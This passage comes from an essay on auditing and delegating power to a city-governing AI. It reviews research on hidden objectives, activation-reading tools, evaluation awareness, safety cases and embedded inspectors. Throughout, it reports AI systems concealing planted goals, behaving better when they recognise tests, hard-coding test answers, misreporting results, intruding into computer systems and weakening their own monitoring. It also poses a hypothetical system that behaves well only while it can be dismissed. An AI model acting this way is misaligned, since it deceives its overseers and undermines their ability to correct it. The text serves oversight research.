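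But the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only when the autoencoder's training data included the documents about the invented paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the tool may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating text. Auditors would have no such text to find if a city's system had learned to hoard from twenty good years.

A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a short written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

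Agents with this tool could find the planted objective without access to the training data. In a typical success, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that linked this to known errors in reward models. The tool's training data hadn't included the invented documents, but the tool began as a copy of the target model, so it inherited some knowledge of them. Agents with a sparse autoencoder found signs of individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the objective behind them.

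The new tool's descriptions often contain invented details, so its makers look for themes that recur. The result depended on where in the network they took the activations. When they took them from a later point, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the reward model.

Access to more training data didn't always help. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with full access mostly searched the data from later training because they assumed the problem came from there.

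### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

Testing audits on only one planted objective is narrow, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. One behaviour is a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents that described it, and then received either weaker or stronger training against confessing it.

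An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each target 16 times with each tool, and could always hold ordinary conversations with the target as well. The table gives the agent's overall success rate with some of the tools.

| Tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | The agent writes the target's instructions and questions it | 35.5% |
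| Text completion | The target continues plain text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The target writes what a user might say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The agent supplies the first words of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Staged scenarios | The agent reads records of the target's conduct in 50 automated tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool adds a pattern linked to honesty to the target's activations | 22.3% |

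The table's results for text completion, user sampling and prefilling come from versions in which a second model wrote many varied prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than conversation, partly because the agent rarely used them well.

A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. A council would receive the same ten guesses without knowing which, if any, was right.

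The three best tools don't read activations. Tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the behaviour came from documents and the training against confessing was weak, but lowered it by three to four points after the stronger training. Success averaged 22.2% on the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. On those targets, no tool beat conversation by more than about two points.

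Agents sometimes missed good clues that their tools found. For example, one planted behaviour was to fake solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. Honesty steering often made models confess to misconduct they hadn't engaged in. A more capable auditor might avoid both problems.

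In one of the behaviours, the model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, much like a budget system that behaves differently in front of the council. Conversation rarely exposed this, but when the agent made the model write a user's lines, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent followed this up. It then identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with weaker training. The city's auditors could similarly have the budget system write the letters it expects to receive.

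### Retraining a copy

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a method that doesn't require auditors to guess what triggers the bad behaviour. They built five models that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the answers. In that case, one of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers. These models closely resemble version B of the budget system, which behaves well only while the council can dismiss it. Ten standard attacks failed to distinguish the five models from matched harmless ones.

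Kane and colleagues then retrained copies of both on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, changing only a small random share of the trainable parameters. When they changed 5%, every model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its twin. Both learned the behaviour when too many parameters were changed, and neither did when there were too few.

The method also worked on a fault that nobody had planted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a freely available Chinese model whose responses sometimes include claims to have run code that it cannot run. Retraining 5% of the parameters on examples of this fault had 64% of the effect of retraining all of them. The same treatment had no effect for angry outbursts or recommendations of hard drugs, and an earlier large search had also failed to elicit either behavior.

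The council could retrain a copy of its budget system on examples of hoarding, but it would have to suspect hoarding first. Related examples may be enough, as they were for seven of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues built. The council would also need a baseline for comparison, such as a similar system it trusts. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

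### Behaviours that nobody planted

A planted objective may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training, because it comes from brief training on one subject, which tends to leave a readable trace. It may also be harder to find, because researchers train the model to conceal it, whereas a system that hoards out of habit may not be hiding anything.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected model behaviours that nobody had planted. For each one, they edited the prompt in various ways and measured whether the behaviour changed. In one case, a model made a coding error that seemed to come from misleading names in the code. If so, renaming them should prevent the error.

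Auditing agents then had to predict the effect of each edit. Some saw only the transcript, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an *activation oracle*, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, but none helped here with either of the two target models or any of the three families of auditor.

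The tools usually described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which were already visible in the transcript, but they almost never showed that this part of the prompt had caused the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues note that their cases were simpler than the ones companies most worry about, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. They argue that a tool that fails on simple, checkable causes may well fail on difficult ones.

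Some poor results come from how people read a tool's output. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an oracle that was right only half the time when asked whether a model was being sycophantic, no better than guessing. It tended to answer "no" to everything. But when a sycophantic case was compared with an honest one, the oracle's internal preference for "yes" was higher in the sycophantic case 83% of the time, so it had information that its answers didn't reflect. Even so, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, lists making such tools clearly useful to auditing agents as an open challenge.

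### When the system recognises the test

If version B of the budget system can tell when it is being tested, testers can't distinguish it from version A by its good conduct in tests. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how often current models can tell they are being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 did not voice. In one test, the model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It declined to blackmail him and gave reasons that didn't mention a test, but the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario. In ten of 16 sets of tests, signs of evaluation awareness appeared in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those ten sets the model never voiced suspicion. In ordinary coding work, the signs appeared in 4% of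 transcripts. These were two conversations, both about designing tests.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked their method by rewriting the prompts in 11 sets of tests to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11. This supports using the method to compare tests, but not to estimate how often the model knows it is being tested.

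The rate of test awareness seems to be rising. Companies publish a *system card* with each new model to report its test results. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, internal readings link awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, as Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. Cheema complains that the card barely indicates how this awareness affects the model's behaviour. That effect matters because a system that recognises every test but behaves the same anyway would be no problem for the council.

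Some outside evidence suggests that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the city's tests were as obvious as that line, the council would see about a fifth of the misconduct that would occur outside them. The 34% may understate how often the model cheats when it doesn't suspect a test, because it could have suspected one without being told.

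Another approach is to suppress the model's awareness of being tested by intervening on its internals. When Anthropic did this to Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and assist with misuse, with limited effects elsewhere, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect a test. Or wondering about a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also wonder about tests in real use.

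### Asking the system about its goals

The auditors could also ask the system what it is pursuing. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, the models often admitted to the planted behaviour, which suggests they had some knowledge of it. The training made confessions much rarer but left the behaviour in place. So a confession would be worth investigating, but a denial is weak evidence, because training can produce one whatever the system's objective is.

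A model may also fail to mention what influenced its answer, even if nobody trained it to hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, after instructions that showed a reward for even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they altered its activations to make the reward look like a penalty, it gave odd numbers more often, which showed that the reward had influenced its answers.

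Peralice found a more worrying kind of misreport. Fable 5.2 reported different numbers from the ones its code used, and the difference mattered. Its accounts of its solutions looked so honest that the cheating flags at first seemed to be grading errors.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes interviews in which the concern the model raised most often was that its own reports might not be valid. It often noted that it might give positive answers only because training had taught it to. This concern is sensible, but it may also be a product of training.

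Training can also make self-reports more accurate. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict whether a change to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, even at a task they had not been trained on, which was judging whether a hint in the prompt had affected their answer. A council could ask such a system how it would budget if unemployment doubled, then check the answer by giving a copy of the system those figures and seeing how it budgets. It is harder to check what the system would do once nobody could dismiss it, because the copy would have to believe that nobody could.

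### What a clean audit is worth

An audit that finds a bad objective is stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. In the earlier example, after a good test record, there was still a 14% chance that the council had version B. Suppose an audit exposes B 58% of the time, the best overall rate in the table, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of B falls to about 6.5%. At the 22% success rate for the hardest models, the chance falls only to about 11.5%.

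Repeating the audit may not help much, because the same method tends to miss the same things. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent, using only conversation, identified a planted concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but on one group of models it identified planted opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16.

Audits work better on models that don't conceal what they are doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide the sabotage, and flagged neither of two harmless models.

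A developer has to combine several kinds of evidence to argue that a problem is absent. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But if models can tell when they are being tested, this could weaken both the evidence from alignment tests and the evidence from earlier models, which may have recognised their tests too. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

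Even a search for events that have already happened can miss some. Anthropic used AI agents to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems, and reported three. In August 2026, a fourth turned up in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked. Monitoring a system after it starts acting for the population could catch what an audit missed, but only if the monitoring stays intact. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they worked under.

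Auditors of a governing AI would also have to recognise a good objective, which none of these experiments tested. The planted objective of pleasing reward models was unusually distinct, because it was based on one invented paper and a short description fitted all the odd behaviour. Benevolence towards 300,000 people may have no single internal signature, and could consist of thousands of separate tendencies about clinics, rents and reserves, some of them in conflict. Both versions would also need a detailed representation of residents' welfare, since even Version B must distinguish good budgets from bad ones to avoid being replaced. Auditors who found such a representation could not tell from that alone which version they had.

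An audit can give the council a kind of access to an AI system that it has never had to a human official. Nobody can read a finance director's thoughts, interview 16 identical copies of her, or retrain one of them to see which bad habits come easily. Despite their negative results, Karvonen and colleagues still think that tools for reading activations can be valuable, because these tools give evidence about internal states that no other method provides. That is a good reason to demand full access before appointing a system. But access doesn't make the system easier to trust than the director, because the council understands people far better than it understands activations, and it can dismiss her if it turns out to be wrong about her.

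## How the evidence could be combined before authority is delegated

The council could keep the power to dismiss an AI system as well, and delegate only as much authority as its evidence supports. To decide how much, it could write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Other industries where failures can kill people already use them. A safety case starts from one top claim, divides it into sub-claims, and gives the evidence for each.

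### A safety case for the city's AI

The council's top claim might be that, for the next 12 months, this version of the system can set the bus budget, within 10% of last year's amounts, with an acceptably small chance of serious harm that the council can't undo. The claim is limited to one version, one task and one period, and doesn't mention benevolence. The table divides the claim into four sub-claims. The council should write the last column before the system starts work, because the council will be tempted to explain away bad signs later.

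| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is acceptable | Residents have discussed the rule and seen which budgets it would choose | A separate measure of wellbeing falls while the system's score rises |
| The system pursues the objective | Training records, audits of its internals, realistic tests, a monitored trial | It tampers with a monitor, or behaves worse when a test is harder to recognise |
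| Its predictions are good enough | Forecasts it filed in advance, comparisons between districts | Results fall outside its 90% ranges far more than 10% of the time |
| The council can reverse errors | Payment limits, drills in which staff take over | A drill fails, or the system makes a commitment that outlasts its mandate |

Suppose the council is 90% sure of each of the four sub-claims, and the sub-claims would fail for unrelated reasons. The chance that all four hold is only 66%. But lasting harm requires both a failure (a bad objective, a system that pursues something else, or a bad prediction) and a council that cannot reverse the damage. The chance of at least one of those three failures is 27%, and the chance that one occurs and the council also fails to reverse the damage is 2.7%.

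The reasons may well be related, though, because a system with the wrong goal might hide the damage or obstruct the repair. If the council fails to reverse such a system's errors half the time, the chance of lasting harm rises to 6.7%.

These percentages are invented, and well-founded ones would be hard to get. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for *scheming* (covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend), proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators should try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that this is premature, because companies don't usually make claims clear enough to check and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. She thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over months.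 That is a good reason to distrust any single number in a safety case, but writing the claims down would still show the council which ones it has little evidence for.

The claim that the system pursues its objective needs dividing further. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four things a developer must be able to claim with confidence:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
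- Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency to do so.
- It never tried to while the company was using it internally.
- Monitors would detect any reasoning about subversion.

A clean record of internal use means little unless the claim about monitors is also true. OpenAI tested a new monitoring system by replaying situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. The system caught considerably more of the misconduct than before, and OpenAI judged everything it missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model had tried without a good reason to get into other employees' computers. The council could run the same kind of test, but only on misconduct that someone has already found.

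All four claims could also be true of the system that learned to build up reserves, because it doesn't subvert anyone. The council would need separate evidence that the system had learned the right goal, such as its budgets for a wide range of simulated recessions.

### What a good record is worth

Suppose the system has set bus budgets for 300 months, or 25 years, without a disaster. If every month carries the same risk p, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is

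(1 − p)<sup>300</sup>

When the monthly risk p is 1%, the probability of this record is about 5%. A higher risk would have made the record even less likely, so the council can say with 95% confidence that the monthly risk is below about 1%. But a monthly risk of 1% adds up to about 11% a year. The table gives the corresponding limits for other records.

| Months without a disaster | Highest plausible monthly risk | Highest plausible yearly risk |
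|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 95% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 3,600 | 0.08% | 1.0% |

The true risk may be far lower than these limits, but the record alone can't show that. Showing that the yearly risk is below 1% would take about three centuries. Using the same system in 300 cities would produce 300 months of records in one month, but these would be weaker evidence than 300 independent months, because every copy would face the same recession at once and might make the same mistake.

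The calculation also holds only if the system's behaviour does not change once its authority grows. Version B fails this condition because it behaves well only while the council can dismiss it. Even if the system is honest, its record with buses is weak evidence of how it would handle clinics. The council should therefore start a new count whenever it extends the mandate, and it will usually have to decide on the next extension long before the count reaches 300.

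### A measure the system never sees

In several of the cases where governments and companies used a number to guide their decisions, a second source of data exposed the distortion. The council could deliberately create such a source, for example by having a university interview a random sample of residents every year about their health, money, homes and friendships. Neither the system nor the company that trains it would see the answers, and the system would not set the interviewers' budget.

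The council would also have to limit how it uses the interview results. If it tried ten versions of the system and kept the one with the best results, it would be optimising for the interviews, and they would gradually stop being an independent check. It is safer to use the results as a warning, with a clear fall leading to an investigation or a halt, and not to train the system to raise them.

Such an alarm would be fairly crude. If the university interviews 1,000 people a year and their wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 2, the council has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the average from one year to the next only if the fall is at least about 0.25 points. Across the city, that is a loss of 75,000 WELLBYs a year. Detecting a fall of 0.1 would take about 6,300 interviews a year. Some disasters would barely affect the average. For example, if 3,000 residents each lost 5 points,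 it would fall by only 0.05. The university should therefore interview extra people in hostels, care homes and the poorest districts, and report their results separately.

### Starting with decisions the council can undo

For the first year, the system could write budgets that nobody carries out, while the council compares them with its own. It could then set bus timetables, which staff could change back within weeks, and later decide some spending on parks and clinics. The council would keep decisions that are hard to undo, such as selling land, borrowing for thirty years or changing the system's mandate.

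A decision the city can reverse may still permanently harm a resident. The council can reopen a clinic, but a patient who missed a diagnosis while it was closed may not recover. Small reversible steps can also add up to a permanent change. If the system cuts the bus service a little every month, the bus company may go out of business, and restoring the old timetable won't bring it back. So the council needs to limit the total change over a year as well as the size of each step.

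AI companies have begun to use stages too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A city could stop its budget system just as fast, but contracts the system had already signed would remain in force.

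During each stage, the council could choose at random which districts the system serves and leave the others to council staff. Without random choice, the council might give the system the easiest districts. If there were only six districts, there would be 20 ways to pick three for the system, so even if the system made no difference, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that its three districts did better than all the others. With 20 districts, there are 184,756 ways to pick ten, so a clear difference would be much harder to attribute to luck.

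A fair comparison also requires preventing the system from improving its own districts at the expense of the others, for instance by hiring away their bus drivers. The comparison tests the objective and the predictions together, because it compares how residents are doing under the system with how they would probably have done without it. If the council judges the districts by the university's interviews, the system can't appear to succeed just by raising its own score. The comparison can't test citywide taxes or show how the system would behave with more power.

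### A mandate that lapses

Under an ordinary revocable mandate, the system stays in place until a majority votes to dismiss it, so it would stay if a council of 40 split 20 to 20. If the mandate instead ended after a year unless a majority voted to renew it, the same split would end it. The end date should not depend on the system's cooperation. For example, the city's bank could stop accepting payments from the system after that day.

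This arrangement protects residents even from version B, which has a reason to write good budgets as long as the council can let the mandate lapse. But for the same reason, those budgets are no evidence that the council could safely give up this power. The safety case can support another year of a limited mandate but not the appointment of a ruler, because it relies on the council's ability to reverse errors, which the council would lose as soon as it appointed one.

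The council can realistically let a mandate lapse only if somebody else can do the work. After ten years, the people who knew how to write a budget may have retired, which would make the yearly vote a formality. The districts left to staff keep people in practice as well as providing a comparison. The council could also run a drill each year in which staff take over the system's districts for a month at short notice. Both measures would cost money, and the districts without the system would miss whatever benefits it brings, but these drawbacks are easier to justify as long as nobody can rule out a disaster.

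Authority can also shift without a vote. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines *AI handoff* as the process of people handing significant decision-making power to AI systems, and announces plans to study it in connection with automated AI research. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo has since warned about handoff inside AI companies and called for reports to show the government how much of the relevant work these companies have automated.

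A council could publish similar figures on itself, such as how many of the system's proposals a person read in full, how many the council changed, and how long it spent on them. It could also have someone slip a few serious errors into the drafts and count how many the councillors catch.

### Inspectors inside AI companies

The council would need outsiders to examine the system's internals and training, which AI companies have recently started to allow. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Tests of the finished model also suffer from evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested and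 may behave differently.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic wants to close the gap between what evaluators know about its systems and what it knows itself. It cannot veto the six-member team's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require the team to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

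That restriction mattered in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Almost none of the information removed from METR's earlier assessment of four companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had been important to that report's conclusions.

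A committee of the British Parliament asked why Anthropic had removed the evidence. White (2026), replying for the company on 4 December, refused to provide the full report because the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepts that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. A city council has much less influence than Parliament, but as a customer it could refuse to buy a system unless a few of its members may read the inspectors' full report. Residents would still have to rely on what those members told them about the report.

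Despite these limits, the inspectors were able to disagree publicly with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models that existed in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A threshold like this is useful to a council only if someone other than the supplier can judge whether the system has crossed it.

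OpenAI announced agreements in November with Apollo, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. The terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, without access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can ask for non-public information to be left out. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings. Transluce takes no payment, and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

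Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but points out that it gives Apollo less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

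Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Inspectors learn a lot from tip-offs, so a council should insist that the supplier's employees can talk to its inspectors in private.

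Safety cases are also at an early stage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major training run that rewards a model for its results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each new level of capability. By November it had such documents for Transluce to review. These cases concern whether a company can safely train and use a model. Nobody has yet written one for a system that governs a city. That case would also need evidence that the objective is acceptable to the people the system governs.

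### Whether this is still delegation

One objection is that a system with so many limits is only an adviser. This is correct for decisions that the council can't reverse. The system could recommend selling a park, but the council would have to decide.

The objection is weaker for reversible decisions. A council that approves every change to a timetable in advance has to examine thousands of changes. It can delegate that work by letting the system make the changes, reviewing the results each quarter and keeping the ability to restore the old timetable. The system can then respond to a broken-down bus or a football match without waiting for a vote, and try things that no councillor would have thought of.

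The limits may still block much of the good the system could do. If its best ideas involve rebuilding the city over thirty years, a yearly mandate with a 10% cap will prevent most of them. Nobody knows how much of the benefit of a governing AI would come from such plans. The council could learn more by giving the system a higher cap in some randomly chosen districts, provided the changes remain reversible. Advice alone can also be valuable, as the formula from the shared-pool experiment was.

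### When the system is abler than its inspectors

The more serious objection is that these checks all fail once the system is far more capable than the people running them. Such a system might recognise every test, write reasoning that looks innocent, and predict which residents the university will interview. It might also persuade councillors to renew its mandate with arguments they can't fault.

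Some safeguards depend less than others on understanding the system. A bank can stop accepting the system's payments on a fixed date without knowing what objective the system is pursuing. Inspectors could get help from other AI systems, although those would need checking too. These safeguards don't help much if the system can influence the people who set the date or choose the inspectors.

The council could try to find out when its inspectors are falling behind. Every few months, a separate team could plant hidden objectives in some copies of the system and ask the inspectors to find them, as researchers do when they test audits. If the inspectors found too few, the system's mandate would automatically shrink. Such tests need many copies, because finding eight planted objectives out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. A low score would be a clear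 warning, but a high score would be weaker evidence, because a very capable system might hide its own objective better than any team can hide a planted one.

The inspectors also need time. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of 2024 and most of 2025. If a supplier replaces its system every few months, a four-month inspection may describe a version that is no longer in use. The council could refuse new versions until the inspectors have finished. But it would then fall behind cities and companies that accept them at once, and it might negotiate contracts against those companies' more capable systems.

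A shared limit would reduce that pressure. OpenAI proposed one at the end of November, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, which is what the council most needs to know. But the proposal leaves open where the threshold should be and how a company would pass.
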